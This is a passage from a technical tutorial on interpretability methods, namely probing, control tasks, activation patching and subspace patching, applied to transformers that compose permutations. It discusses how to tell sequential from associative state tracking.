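The same reasoning applies to whole permutations. If position 7 holds s_3 and the window product separately, neither alone gives any information about s_7, and a linear probe that adds up evidence from the two performs at chance. A neural probe can learn all 36 combinations and predict s_7 correctly every time. The linear probe's weakness is useful for finding which layer performs a multiplication, because the probe succeeds only once the network has combined the two pieces.

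This situation should arise in Pythia models, whose layers run attention and the feedforward network in parallel. The feedforward network can't use what attention has fetched until the next layer. Unless attention does part of the multiplication, merging two blocks takes two layers, and a linear state probe's accuracy should improve only at every second layer. A neural probe might recover the state one layer earlier.

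Linear probes alone can miss a finished answer that the network stores in a nonlinear form, so the usual compromise is to fit both linear and neural probes and compare their scores. Jiang did this on parity and bracket counting, using neural probes with 256 hidden units. At the layers where the answer became readable, the neural probes scored at most 0.75 points higher than the linear ones, but in one early layer of a Mamba model they scored about six points higher. A gap like that can mean either that the network stored the answer in a nonlinear form or that the probe computed it from its parts.

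Linear probes can also memorize labels when there are few distinct inputs. With vectors of 768 numbers, a linear classifier can reproduce any labelling of up to 769 points, provided the points are in general position, with no special alignment. S_3 has only 216 possible openings of three actions. If a network spread these out at random, a probe could learn the product of each even though the network had multiplied nothing. There are 1,296 openings of four actions, and on S_5 two actions already give 14,400, so the problem is confined to the start of a sequence. The same applies to window probes, because short windows have equally few combinations.

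### Controls

Hewitt and Liang proposed a general check on this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). To make a control task for a task such as labelling words by part of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every context. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and found that linear probes were more selective than neural probes of similar accuracy.

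*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task depends on the model's activations, not only on the probe. It dropped substantially when the same probes read a model with random weights. The effect would be strong in the permutation task, because S_3 has only six actions and a probe can learn six random labels perfectly at any layer that still encodes a_t. The control would then measure how many layers keep a position's own action, and subtracting its accuracy from the state probe's would make little sense.

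Shuffling the labels avoids this. Jiang swapped whole sequences of correct states between inputs, so each vector was paired with the state at the same position in another sequence. On S_3, the control probes averaged between 17.5 and 17.9 per cent accuracy, while the transformer's probe with unshuffled labels reached 93.8 per cent. The baseline for these controls is 17.7 per cent, slightly above 1/6, because with only two kinds of action the first state can take just two values, which gives a probe that can use position an advantage there.

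*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls to separate two ways position can help a probe. One gives all vectors at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. The other shuffles the real labels within each position, so a probe can use only how common each label is at that position. The second control is more relevant to the permutation task. If every action is a swap, position alone fixes the parity, and the control should score about 33 per cent on S_3, so a state probe with the same score gives no evidence of state information beyond what position provides.

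Probing a randomly initialized network with the same architecture as the trained model shows how much a probe can extract from an arbitrary mixture of the inputs. If the state probe succeeds on the first three positions of the random network, its success on those positions in the trained model is not evidence of composition.

The third control probes the input. At layer 0 each position has only its own action, so a state probe should be right at position 0 and at chance elsewhere, for an average accuracy of 17.5 per cent over 100 actions. A higher figure points to a flaw in the data. But attention can easily give a later layer counts of the earlier tokens, so a baseline that sees only the current token is too weak. In Jiang's example, a model reads brackets of two types and the probe must identify the innermost bracket still open. Predicting from the current token alone gave 49.6 per cent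 accuracy and from the position alone 49.9 per cent, but predicting from the counts of earlier tokens gave 75.5 per cent. Jiang then built a test set on which all the baselines scored exactly 50 per cent.

On S_3, a tally of the actions, which ignores their order, can predict the state after eight actions with 38 per cent accuracy. A state probe at position 7 of an early layer therefore has to beat 38 per cent, rather than the 17 per cent expected by chance, before it suggests that the model has composed the actions in order. The same threshold applies to a window probe on eight actions.

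*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples to learn a mapping scores worse than one that needs few, even if both end up equally accurate. The paper reports that, unlike selectivity, this measure does not depend on tuning the probe.

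### What Li and colleagues found

Li and colleagues trained separate linear probes for the state and its parity at each layer of their S_3 and S_5 models, and tested them on held-out sequences. The state probe's accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth in all the models. This fits the associative and parity-associative rules and counts against the constant-depth rule on S_3, which predicts a sudden jump in accuracy.

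They describe the growth as rough and do not fit a law to it. The uncorrected average makes the shape hard to judge, because under the ideal associative rule it rises only from 17.5 to 30 per cent over the first four layers, and most of the visible rise comes in the next three. A trained network may also use all twelve layers. A hypothetical sequential model that reached 100 positions at layer 12 in equal steps would have solved about half of them by layer 6, giving an average of 59 per cent. An associative model that reached 100 positions at the same layer, multiplying the number solved by a constant factor at each layer, would have solved ten by layer 6, giving an average of 25 per cent. The middle layers are therefore the best place to distinguish the two.

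A steep rise in the late layers need not come from doubling. Sesodia and colleagues trained transformers to follow a path around a cycle of 16 nodes whose links were listed in shuffled order. For a four-step path, only the starting node was readable in the first 25 layers of their 32-layer model. The three intermediate nodes and the answer all became readable between layers 26 and 30. Averaging over the steps in such a model would also produce a curve that stays flat for many layers and then climbs.

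Li and colleagues' breakdown by sequence length makes the doubling reading more plausible. They probed the last token of S_3 sequences of between 5 and 100 actions. Attention can't look ahead, so the last token of a 40-action sequence has the same activations as the 40th token of a longer sequence that starts with the same actions, and the breakdown by length is also a breakdown by position. In both kinds of model, deeper layers held the states of exponentially longer sequences. In the parity-associative models, the probe also gave the correct state a probability of about 1/3 from roughly the second layer on, even for sequences whose full state appeared only in later layers. A probe that knew only the parity would give the same probability.

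The parity probe divided the models more sharply. In one group, it succeeded from an early layer, well before the state probe did. In the other, parity was linearly readable only at the last layer in some models and at no layer in the rest. For every model Li and colleagues examined, this grouping matched the one they obtained by activation patching.

A linear probe can sometimes read a state but not its parity, for example when a position stores the three digits of its permutation as three numbers. The probe can score each candidate permutation by multiplying each of its digits by the stored digit in the same place and adding the products, because this sum is largest when the candidate is the stored permutation. The even permutations 123, 231 and 312 average to (2, 2, 2), and so do the odd permutations 132, 213 and 321. Any linear score therefore has the same average over both sets, so it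 can't be positive for all the even permutations and negative for all the odd ones. Liu and colleagues' construction of the associative rule stores its products in a similar way, as a list of where each starting state ends up.

The parity-associative models stored their states differently. Near the last layer of those trained on S_3, the six states formed the corners of a triangular prism. One direction separated odd states from even ones, and in the plane perpendicular to it, the states formed three pairs, each with one odd and one even state. The pairs varied between runs. For example, 123 could be paired with 213, 312 with 132, and 231 with 321. The last digit is the same within each of these pairs, so the pair gives the place of the third cup and the parity determines the places of the other two. On S_5, a parity-associative model had a similar parity direction and four clusters that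 depended on the position of the digit 1 in the state. Parity and cluster together can't distinguish all 120 states, so the remaining information must lie in directions that the three-dimensional plot leaves out.

A model can also represent only the parity of the state. Zhang and Li's probes could read the state's class from the activations of their transformers, but were near chance on which member of the class it was. In a single layer, this looks the same as a parity-associative model that has not yet finished merging. Only the later layers distinguish the two, because the state probe eventually succeeds in the parity-associative model, while its accuracy on S_3 stays at one in three in the parity-only model.

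## Patching activations that carry partial products

A linear probe can find a prefix state that the model never uses. Activation patching tests whether the model uses its activations by copying them from one run into another and checking whether the answer changes to match. In the permutation task, the copied activations should hold partial products, either prefix states or window products, so the places where patching changes the answer this way show the route those products take to the answer.

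### One changed action

The experimenter takes a clean sequence and changes one action to get a corrupted one. A patched run then has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean sequence and save the residual stream at every position after every layer.
2. Start running the model on the corrupted sequence.
3. After a chosen layer, overwrite the vectors at chosen positions with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the output with the clean and corrupted answers.

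Patching every prefix of a 100-action sequence at every layer takes 1,300 runs of a twelve-layer model, counting the input as layer 0. Copying the clean activations at all positions in any one layer must reproduce the clean answer exactly, because the later layers receive no other input. If it doesn't, the code has an error.

Permutations suit this method because changing one action always changes the final state. Since each permutation can be undone, the final state and the other actions together determine a_0.

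It is also better to change only one action. Under the associative rule, if all eight actions differed between the two sequences, copying the clean s_3 into the corrupted run would combine it with the corrupted product of a_4 to a_7, and the result would usually be the wrong answer for both sequences. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) compare this kind of structure to an AND gate, where restoring one input has no effect while the other is still wrong. They recommend narrow changes for exploratory work.

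Copying clean activations into a corrupted run shows which activations are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run shows which ones the answer depends on. The two directions can give different results, most often when the model has more than one way to compute the answer.

### The normalised logit difference

The usual score compares the probabilities of the two answers. For each run, let

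LD = log p(clean answer) - log p(corrupted answer)

Li and colleagues then rescale the patched run's value, so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1:

NLD = (LD_patched - LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean - LD_corrupted)

In the eight-action example, replacing a_0 = 213 with 132 changes the answer from 312 to 123. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Run | p(312) | p(123) | LD |
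|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.02 | 3.81 |
| Corrupted | 0.02 | 0.90 | -3.81 |
| Patched | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 |

The NLD is (1.10 + 3.81) / (3.81 + 3.81), or 0.64. It would be above 1 if a patch raised the logit difference above its value on the clean sequence.

A score of 0.5 is ambiguous. The model may split most of its probability evenly between the two answers, or it may put most of it on a third state and give both answers the same small probability. The experimenter should therefore record the probabilities of all six states as well as the score.

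The choice of score can also change which positions look important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-2 XL on factual questions and used a ratio to measure how strongly a patch's effect concentrated on the last word of the subject. The ratio was 4.33 when the score was a probability and 1.22 when it was a logit difference. With another way of corrupting the input, the ratios were 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so the word stood out only when the score was a probability.

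When the model gets a pair wrong, the denominator can be negative or close to zero. Li and colleagues use the model's most probable outputs as the two answers, so the denominator can't be negative. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) uses the task's correct answers and takes the absolute value of the denominator. On permutations, it is simpler to drop the pairs that the model gets wrong.

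### Prefixes, suffixes and single positions

In prefix patching, the experimenter copies the activations at positions 0 to t in a given layer. When the corrupted action is a_0, the shortest prefix that restores the answer shows how far a_0's influence must have travelled by that layer. This distance should grow by one position per layer under the sequential rule and roughly double each layer under the associative rule.

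Copying a single position shows which position carries the partial product. Under either ideal rule, it is enough to copy the last position of the shortest prefix that restores the answer. In the eight-action example, this is position 3 after layer 2 for the associative model. A trained model may spread the information over several positions, and then copying a prefix still restores the answer but copying any single position does not. Copying a window of a few neighbouring positions is a compromise between these two methods.

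Suffix patching covers positions from t up to the one before the last. It is most useful for finding which late positions the model has finished with. Li and colleagues did this by deletion, which means overwriting vectors in a clean run with zeros. Their score for deletion is

(LD_clean - LD_deleted) / LD_clean

so 0 means that the deletion made no difference and 1 means that the model's preference for the clean answer has gone. A high value marks a position that the model needs, whereas in the earlier formula a high value marks a position that is enough to restore the answer.

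For the eight-action example, the ideal rules predict that the final answer still depends on these positions:

| After layer | Sequential | Associative | Suffix before position 7 that can go, sequential | Suffix before position 7 that can go, associative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 7 | 0 to 7 | none | none |
| 1 | 1 to 7 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | none | 6 |
| 2 | 2 to 7 | 3, 7 | none | 4 to 6 |
| 3 | 3 to 7 | 7 | none | 0 to 6 |
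| 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 6 |

In a sequential model, the early positions stop mattering first, because the model has already applied their actions to the state but has not yet applied the later ones. In an associative model, every second position stops mattering after layer 1, and the spacing between the positions that still matter doubles with each layer.

Suffix patching leaves out the last position because that position produces the answer. In late layers, its vector contains everything the model has worked out, so copying it always restores the answer and deleting it nearly always destroys the answer. Li and colleagues give this reason for excluding it. With a_0 corrupted, copying the last position alone shows the layer at which the final product is complete, but not how the model computed it.

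### What Li and colleagues found

Li and colleagues patched prefixes in Pythia models trained on S_3 and S_5, using pairs that differed in the first action. In every model, the length of the prefix that later layers no longer used grew roughly exponentially with depth. They found no sign of step-by-step simulation or of the L-shaped pattern that the constant-depth algorithm should produce on S_3.

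Twelve layers are too few to process 100 actions at one update per layer, so the strict sequential pattern was unlikely from the start. The patching results are also evidence against faster sequential models, in which the boundary would move by the same amount at each layer. The published plots show prototypical models, and Li and colleagues did not fit a curve to them, so the evidence is strong for the general shape but weaker for the rate of growth.

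Separating the pairs by parity divided the models into two types. When the clean and corrupted answers had the same parity, both types showed the exponential boundary. When the parities differed, only the associative models did. In the parity-associative models, patches applied before roughly layers 3 to 5 gave answers of the correct parity. After those layers, any patch that left out the last position gave answers of the wrong parity, because the parity was already stored there.

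The plots for parity-associative models, averaged over both kinds of pair, show the expected middle region of partial restoration. Li and colleagues confirmed that patches in this region led to predictions with the wrong parity specifically.

The probes detect the parity a little earlier, at around layer 2 on S_3. This may be because the last position holds an early estimate of the parity, which a probe can read before later layers revise it using information from other positions. The models in the two analyses may also have differed.

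Deletion gave consistent results. The length of the suffix that could be deleted without affecting the prediction grew exponentially with depth. Deleting any single position in the early layers greatly harmed the prediction, and the positions that mattered were more widely spaced in deeper layers, as in the table's associative column.

Attention patterns, which show where each position reads from, are consistent with the patching results. In the parity-associative models, some early heads attended almost exclusively to odd actions, as a model needs to do to count them. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it attended significantly more to odd actions than to even ones. They tested lengths from 5 up to 80 on S_3 and up to 50 on S_5.

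| Task | Best head, parity-associative model (%) | Best head, associative model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| S_3 | 90.1 | 3.3 |
| S_5 | 83.6 | 5.9 |

The highest-scoring heads in the parity-associative models were all in the first four layers. Some of them covered only part of the sequence, such as the middle or the end.

In the associative models, the strongest attention links to the final position formed a tree, with wider spacing in later layers. This evidence is weaker because the plots cover three example sequences and keep only links with a weight above 0.95 that also pass two ranking filters. Even after this filtering, the tree contained redundant and crossing links. Li and colleagues suspect that several trees overlap, some of them serving predictions at earlier positions.

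### Corrupting an action in the middle

All of these prefix patches trace one action, a_0. Its effect passes through prefix states, because any product that includes the first action and everything up to some position is a prefix state. The associative rule is distinctive because late positions also compute products over windows that exclude a_0, before they have any state to apply them to. Corrupting a later action tests whether this happens, and it makes the last position informative.

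In the eight-action example, suppose 231 replaces a_6 = 312. The answer changes from 312 to 123, which are both even permutations. The experimenter copies only the activation at position 7 after layer 1 from the clean run into the corrupted run.

- Under the associative rule, position 7 already holds the product of a_6 and a_7, which is 132 in the clean run and 213 in the corrupted one. No later step on the way to the answer reads position 6. The patch therefore restores 312 completely, and the NLD is 1.
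- Under the sequential rule, position 7 still holds only its own action, 321, in both runs. The patch copies a vector over an identical one, the output stays at 123, and the NLD is 0.

The table shows the first layer after which copying position 7 alone restores the answer when other actions are corrupted. The values for the constant-depth rule hold if layer 1 finds the parities, layer 2 adds up the rotations, and the replacement action has the same parity as the original.

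| Corrupted action | Sequential | Associative | Constant-depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| a_7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a_6 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| a_4 or a_5 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| a_0 to a_3 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

The test has a practical advantage over corrupting a_0 because, under the associative rule, the last position holds the product of the last 2^l actions after layer l, whatever the length of the sequence. With 100 actions, the patch should reach back 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 100 actions after layers 0 to 7. At that length, the boundary for a_0 would stay at position 3 for four layers and then jump.

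A single success with a_6 would be weak evidence, since a sequential layer that makes two updates at once might combine a_6 and a_7 first. Stronger evidence requires the reach to keep growing across layers. The mixed rule, which builds blocks of four and then advances the state one block per layer, agrees with the associative rule on eight actions but not on 16. If the experimenter corrupts a_8 and copies position 15 after layer 3, the associative rule predicts full restoration, while the mixed rule predicts none until layer 5. Trained layers may need two steps per merge, especially in Pythia models, so the pattern of growth matters more than the layer at which the reach first grows.

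Restoration shows that information about a_6 reaches the answer through position 7. It doesn't show that position 7 has multiplied the two actions, because the vector could encode them separately. A third sequence whose last two actions are 213 and 312 can test this. Their product is also 132, so the sequence's vector at position 7 should restore 312 just as well. If it doesn't, later layers are using something about the two actions besides their product.

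No published study appears to have run the middle-action test. The closest experiment is by Zhang and Li, who changed the action just before position 32 or 64 to its inverse. This shifted one running count by two and left the other tracked quantities, the current action and all later actions unchanged. They then copied activations between the two runs, using 6,144 pairs on each of three trained models, to find which ones carried the effect of the changed count. Their experiment examines how a model uses a running count at one position, but it doesn't measure how far back a position's partial product extends, as the middle-action test would.

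### When the average describes no pair

The parity-associative models show how an average over pairs can mislead. Take the eight-action example again, in a model that stores parity and rotation count separately and has found the parities by layer 1. After layer 2, the experimenter copies positions 0 to 3 from the clean run, whose answer is 312. S_3 offers five replacements for a_0:

| Replacement for a_0 | Corrupted answer | Output after the patch | NLD |
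|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | 123 | 312 | 1 |
| 321 | 231 | 312 | 1 |
| 123 | 132 | 213 | about 0.5 |
| 231 | 321 | 213 | about 0.5 |
| 312 | 213 | 213 | 0 |

The average NLD is 0.6, and the average probability of the clean answer is 0.4, but neither average describes any of the five pairs. On S_5, the averages are about 0.74 and 0.50. A plot of the middle region can therefore look quite different depending on the score, even for the same model. To avoid these problems, we can separate pairs by parity and tabulate which state the model outputs as well as how much the score moves.

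Averaging the ratios is also risky, because a pair with a tiny denominator can dominate. Suppose one patch recovers 4 units of a possible 8 and another moves the output by 0.6 when the possible range is 0.2. The ratios are 0.5 and 3, which average 1.75. Dividing the total movement by the total range gives 4.6 / 8.2, or 0.56. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) pool patching effects this way in *Whose Effect Is It?*.

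### Zero vectors

The model may never encounter a zero vector in normal use. If zeroing the activation at a position destroys the answer, the position may have carried a needed product, or the strange input may have disrupted the layers that read it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. They consider the average activation slightly more principled, but on S_3 it has the same problem. In the parity-associative models, the six states form the corners of a triangular prism near the last layer, so their average lies inside the prism and represents no state.

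Setting an activation to zero can give later layers an input they don't normally receive. The preferred remedy is to copy activations from a real run on another sequence. In the permutation task, this replaces one stored permutation with another that the later layers can process. If that isn't possible, the experimenter can give more weight to deletions that have no effect. If the answer stays the same when a position is set to zero, the model probably did not need that position, however unusual the replacement was. By this standard, Li and colleagues' finding that long suffixes can be deleted in late layers is better supported than their finding that every position matters in early layers.

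Patching in activations copied from a real run can still put the model in an unnatural state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, and that some of these shifts are harmless while others activate hidden circuits. A prefix patch also combines clean states up to position t with corrupted states after it, a combination that no input would produce.

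### Redundant paths

Suppose that position 4 keeps a copy of s_3 and that position 7 can read the state from either place. Deleting either position alone then has no effect, so an experimenter who deletes one position at a time would conclude that the model doesn't need s_3. If a patch instead copies the clean activation into position 3 but leaves a corrupted state at position 4, the model receives conflicting information, and the patch may only partly restore the correct answer.

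Heimersheim and Nanda describe such structures as OR gates. In an ideal OR gate, copying a clean value into either branch restores the answer, but corrupting either branch alone leaves it unchanged. They also discuss backup heads, which take over when another part of the model fails. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so the original component appeared to have only about 30 per cent of its true effect.

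To deal with redundancy, the experimenter can patch in both directions and compare the results, and can patch groups of positions together. Deleting positions 3 and 4 together would expose the dependence that single deletions missed, which is one reason to treat prefixes as the main test and single positions as a refinement. When the route is in question, path patching can separate the branches by letting a copied activation affect only one chosen later component. The crossing links in Li and colleagues' attention trees suggest that redundancy is a concern in these models.

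### Copying part of a vector

Every patch so far replaces a position's whole vector. An experimenter who has found a parity direction might want to copy only that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such patches can succeed through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. The hidden layer has three units with values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no connection to the output, and the second is always 0, so the third does all the work. Now take an input of 1 and copy from a run with an input of 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first and second units:

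- The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1).
- The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The output is exactly what replacing the input would produce, but the third unit still has its old value. The patch transferred the difference in the disconnected first unit to the dormant second one.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on sentences in which the model must name the person who receives something. They trained a direction in a feedforward layer so that copying the activation along it would change which name the model preferred. Copying along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, while copying the layer's whole activation strengthened it by 8 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. They proposed this removal as a check, and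 argued that directions in the residual stream were less prone to the illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that these effects are facts about how networks represent information, and that the check can reject good explanations. They applied it to the third unit of the small network, which carries the signal. After the removal, copying from input 5 into input 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the check rejected a correct direction.

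That result depends on the length used for the remaining part of the direction. Wu and colleagues use its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues describe copying along the line it spans, which requires restoring it to unit length. At unit length, the third unit gives an output of 5 and passes. The misleading direction also gives 5 and passes, because the output depends only on the component along one line in the hidden space, and the remaining part of either direction lies along that line. At reduced length, the misleading direction gives 2.6 and the correct one 1.8, so both fail. The check therefore can't separate the two in this example under either reading. Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from GPT-2 weak, since the learned direction changed the model's actual answer at most 4.2 per cent of the time.

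Tanyel and Ayvaz show that, to a first approximation, the effects of copying perpendicular parts of a vector add up to the effect of copying all of it. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must have an opposing effect. In one model and sentence, copying the part along a learned direction had an effect of 0.86, while copying the whole vector at the same position had an effect of 0.10, on a scale where replacing the whole input counts as 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of the excess in learned directions to the training objective, which rewards a larger effect.

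Their remedy is to also copy the whole vector at the same layer and position, and to report its effect alongside that of the learned direction. If only the learned direction has an effect, that isn't evidence that the network uses that position. They also rerun the patch with the later layers' attention patterns held fixed, which removed 89 per cent of the learned direction's effect in that case. The comparison measures how large the effects are, not whether the direction is the right one, since in the small network the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole vector.

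Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built hidden pathways into four pretrained models, so they knew which successful patches depended on those pathways. Checking whether the patched vector lay close to natural ones did not help identify these patches, and on a pronoun task two common distance measures did worse than chance. A better test limited the later units to the range of values they take in normal runs and measured how much of the answer disappeared. It worked when the hidden pathway pushed individual units outside that range, but was unreliable when only the combination of their values was unusual.

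In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful patches depended on out-of-range units. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did for one kind of learned direction on subject–verb agreement, whose training had deliberately excluded the genuine signal. Dormant pathways therefore seem to be mainly a problem when searching for directions. Li and colleagues' patches copy whole vectors without training, so they are much less exposed to it.

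In a parity-associative model trained on S_3, the prism pairs each even state with an odd one, which allows a more demanding test of a parity direction. Copying only the component along that direction from a run of opposite parity, at the last position and late in the network, should change each of the six states into its partner. A direction that only pushed the output towards one favoured answer would not produce all six changes.

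## Why a successful probe does not show recurrence

Probe results invite the following argument that a transformer tracks its state step by step:

- A linear probe can read the prefix states from the model's activations.
- The prefix states of earlier positions become readable at earlier layers.
- The model therefore computes each state from the one before it.

Recurrence means that the model computes s_t from a stored s_(t-1). A successful probe shows only which layers contain which states. This supports recurrence only if no other method would produce the states in the same order across layers, the model does not compute each state afresh from the actions, and the model uses the states that the probe finds. Any of these assumptions can be false.

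### Other algorithms produce the same order

Under both the associative and sequential rules, the state at a later position never appears in an earlier layer than the state at a preceding position. The rank correlation between position and the first layer at which the probe succeeds is therefore high for both. It is 1 for a sequential model, and 0.93 on eight actions and 0.96 on 100 for an ideal associative model, which could be mistaken for strong evidence of step-by-step updating. This ordering is evidence against a tree-shaped method such as the Blelloch scan, which computes the state at position 3 before the state at position 2.

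The two rules complete states at different rates. In the eight-action example, the associative rule completes s_4 to s_7 together in layer 3. A layer can read only what earlier layers have written, so a network that completes s_6 and s_7 in the same layer can't have computed s_7 from the finished s_6. In the models of Li and colleagues, the number of readable states grew roughly exponentially with depth, so many states must have become readable together in the later layers. This is good evidence against a step-by-step chain, although a linear probe may find a state a layer or two after the network has computed it.

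A steady rate would not prove recurrence either. Consider an invented rule in which each position keeps its own action available and does all its own multiplying. In layer l, position t fetches the action l places back and multiplies it into the product it already has:

h_(t,l) = a_(t-l) h_(t,l-1), if l ≤ t

At position 7 of the example, this gives:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
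| Action fetched | – | a_6 = 312 | a_5 = 132 | a_4 = 231 | a_3 = 213 | a_2 = 321 | a_1 = 132 | a_0 = 213 |
| Product at position 7 | 321 | 132 | 123 | 231 | 321 | 123 | 132 | 312 (s_7) |

Under this rule, positions 0 to l hold their prefix states after layer l, as they do under the sequential rule. A state probe would therefore give the same result for both rules at every position and layer, even though no position uses another position's state under this one. A network has little reason to learn this rule, which is as slow as the sequential one and takes 28 multiplications instead of seven. Prefix patching would distinguish the two, because under this rule position 7 doesn't fetch a_0 from position 0 until layer 7.

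### The training signal puts the state in the last layer

Training with a loss on every prefix makes the last layer encode s_t, whatever algorithm the model uses, so a probe that succeeds there only recovers the model's answer. The last layer is also the only one whose output cannot support recurrence within a forward pass, because no attention layer remains to carry s_(t-1) to position t. In Jiang's four-layer S_3 transformers, the probe's corrected accuracy roughly doubled at the last layer, so about half of the states the probe could read became readable only there, where no later position could use them.

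An experiment with brackets shows how strongly the training target shapes what a probe finds. Jiang trained two groups of four-layer transformers on the same sequences, which used two types of bracket. One group learned to predict the type of the innermost bracket still open, and the other learned to predict how deeply the brackets were nested. Jiang then probed both groups for the type of the innermost open bracket, on a test set where guessing from simple counts gives 50 per cent:

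| Trained to predict | Layer 1 (%) | Layer 2 (%) | Layer 3 (%) | Layer 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of the innermost open bracket | 53.0 | 72.8 | 96.1 | 100 |
| Nesting depth | 49.8 | 54.5 | 54.3 | 54.2 |

The inputs, architecture and probed positions were the same. The accuracies in the first row rise layer by layer because the model was computing that answer, and any algorithm that takes several layers could produce such a rise.

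The layer at which a state becomes readable may also depend on which positions carry the training loss. When Jiang computed the loss at a random 2 per cent of the positions where the task was defined, the probe's accuracy at the second layer was 98.3 per cent. When the loss covered only the positions that Jiang later probed, accuracy was 72.8 per cent, although the model received far more labels. Jiang noticed this effect after the fact and did not test it separately.

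### Recomputed and carried states

A probe for the state s_t can succeed whether the model carries its state forward or recomputes it, because both leave s_t in the residual stream. At position t, a model carries its state if it computes s_t from the s_(t-1) that an earlier layer stored, and recomputes it if it computes s_t directly from the actions.

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) studied this difference on a counting task. The model reads between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens and a trigger token, then must produce one response token for each demonstration token and stop. A program with a single running count could solve this by adding one for each demonstration token, subtracting one for each response and stopping at zero.

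Grant and colleagues prove that a transformer needs enough layers to carry such a count. They assume that s_0 is in the residual stream from the start, and that an attention layer can write state s_(m+1) at one position only if s_m is already in the residual stream at the previous position. L layers then can't get beyond s_L, as in the sequential algorithm. Carrying a count through 20 demonstration tokens and 20 responses takes 40 updates, but the transformers in the study had two layers and were still more than 99 per cent accurate.

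The bound assumes one update per layer. That assumption is weak for counting, because one layer could add up the last 20 tokens and combine the total with a stored count. The bound is also of little use for methods between purely sequential and purely parallel tracking. Under the associative rule, for example, position 7 reads the carried state s_3 from position 3 and combines it with the product of the last four actions, which it computes without using any state.

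For this reason, the experiments matter more than the proof. Grant and colleagues ran the model on one sequence, replaced its vector at the current position after the first layer with a vector from another sequence, and let the model continue. If the first sequence has two responses left to produce and the other has nine, a model that carries its count in that vector should produce nine more responses, while a model that recomputes the count from the tokens should produce two.

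The models kept to the original sequence in 96.4 per cent of trials. A transformer's running count can also be a by-product of position, so Grant and colleagues trained further models on sequences with filler tokens that the models had to ignore. These models kept to the original sequence in 94.9 per cent of trials.

The transformers seem to have added up the tokens anew at each step, counting +1 for a demonstration token and -1 for a response. Grant and colleagues searched the activations for a component that acts as this per-token value. They tested it by copying it between sequences and checking whether the model then stopped at the right point. The model did so in 80.0 per cent of trials for the ordinary models and 93.5 per cent for those trained with filler tokens. They attribute the lower figure to models that relied partly on position. In a simpler one-layer network without positional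 encodings, they changed the attention sum as if it contained one more token, and the stopping point moved as predicted every time.

Replacing the vector at a single position is a limited test because the model might keep the count elsewhere, such as at the trigger token, and read it from there. The per-token results make this less likely but don't exclude it for the two-layer models. Counting is also easier to recompute than composition, because the order of the tokens within each phase doesn't matter. The closest equivalent in the permutation task is the constant-depth algorithm for S_3, in which each position adds up its own totals. In ordinary language, Tang and colleagues found that models gather the relevant information at the last token instead of building up states token by token.

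### Deleting what the probe reads

Inferring recurrence from a successful probe also requires assuming that the model uses the states the probe reads, but a network can represent information it does not need. In Jiang's experiment, transformers learned to sort four bracket types into two groups, a task that does not require distinguishing the types within a group. A probe could still identify the exact type up to 59.1 per cent of the time, against 25.1 per cent by chance. Jiang had predicted at most 30 per cent.

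One way to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds is to remove that information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed this method for language models. For instance, it removed information about a word's part of speech from the representation, passed what was left to the layer that predicts words, and measured the effect on the predictions. It found that high probe accuracy does not mean that the model uses the information for its main task.

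In its simplest form, the method deletes one direction. If w is the direction that a probe uses, scaled to length 1, the experimenter replaces each vector h with

h' = h - (h · w) w

and measures how much accuracy the model loses. A small loss looks like evidence that the model doesn't use the state. That is a mistake unless the deletion has removed the state, and Jiang's preprint *Refit the Probe* shows that it often hasn't. The check is to fit a new probe on the vectors after the deletion. In Jiang's models, the new probe was as accurate as the old one.

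Jiang illustrates the problem with a vector that stores the same value twice, h = (y, y), where y is 1 for odd states and -1 for even ones. If the probe reads only the first number, so that w = (1, 0), deleting its direction leaves (0, y). A new probe can still read y from the second number without error, and so can any later layer that uses the second number or the sum of the two. The model loses no accuracy, although it depends on y. If the probe had weighted the two numbers equally, deleting its direction would have removed both copies. The outcome therefore depends on which of several perfect probes the fitting procedure chooses.

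Real activations rarely contain exact copies, but the problem is general. Let d be the difference between the average vector of odd states and the average vector of even states. After the deletion the difference is

d - (d · w) w

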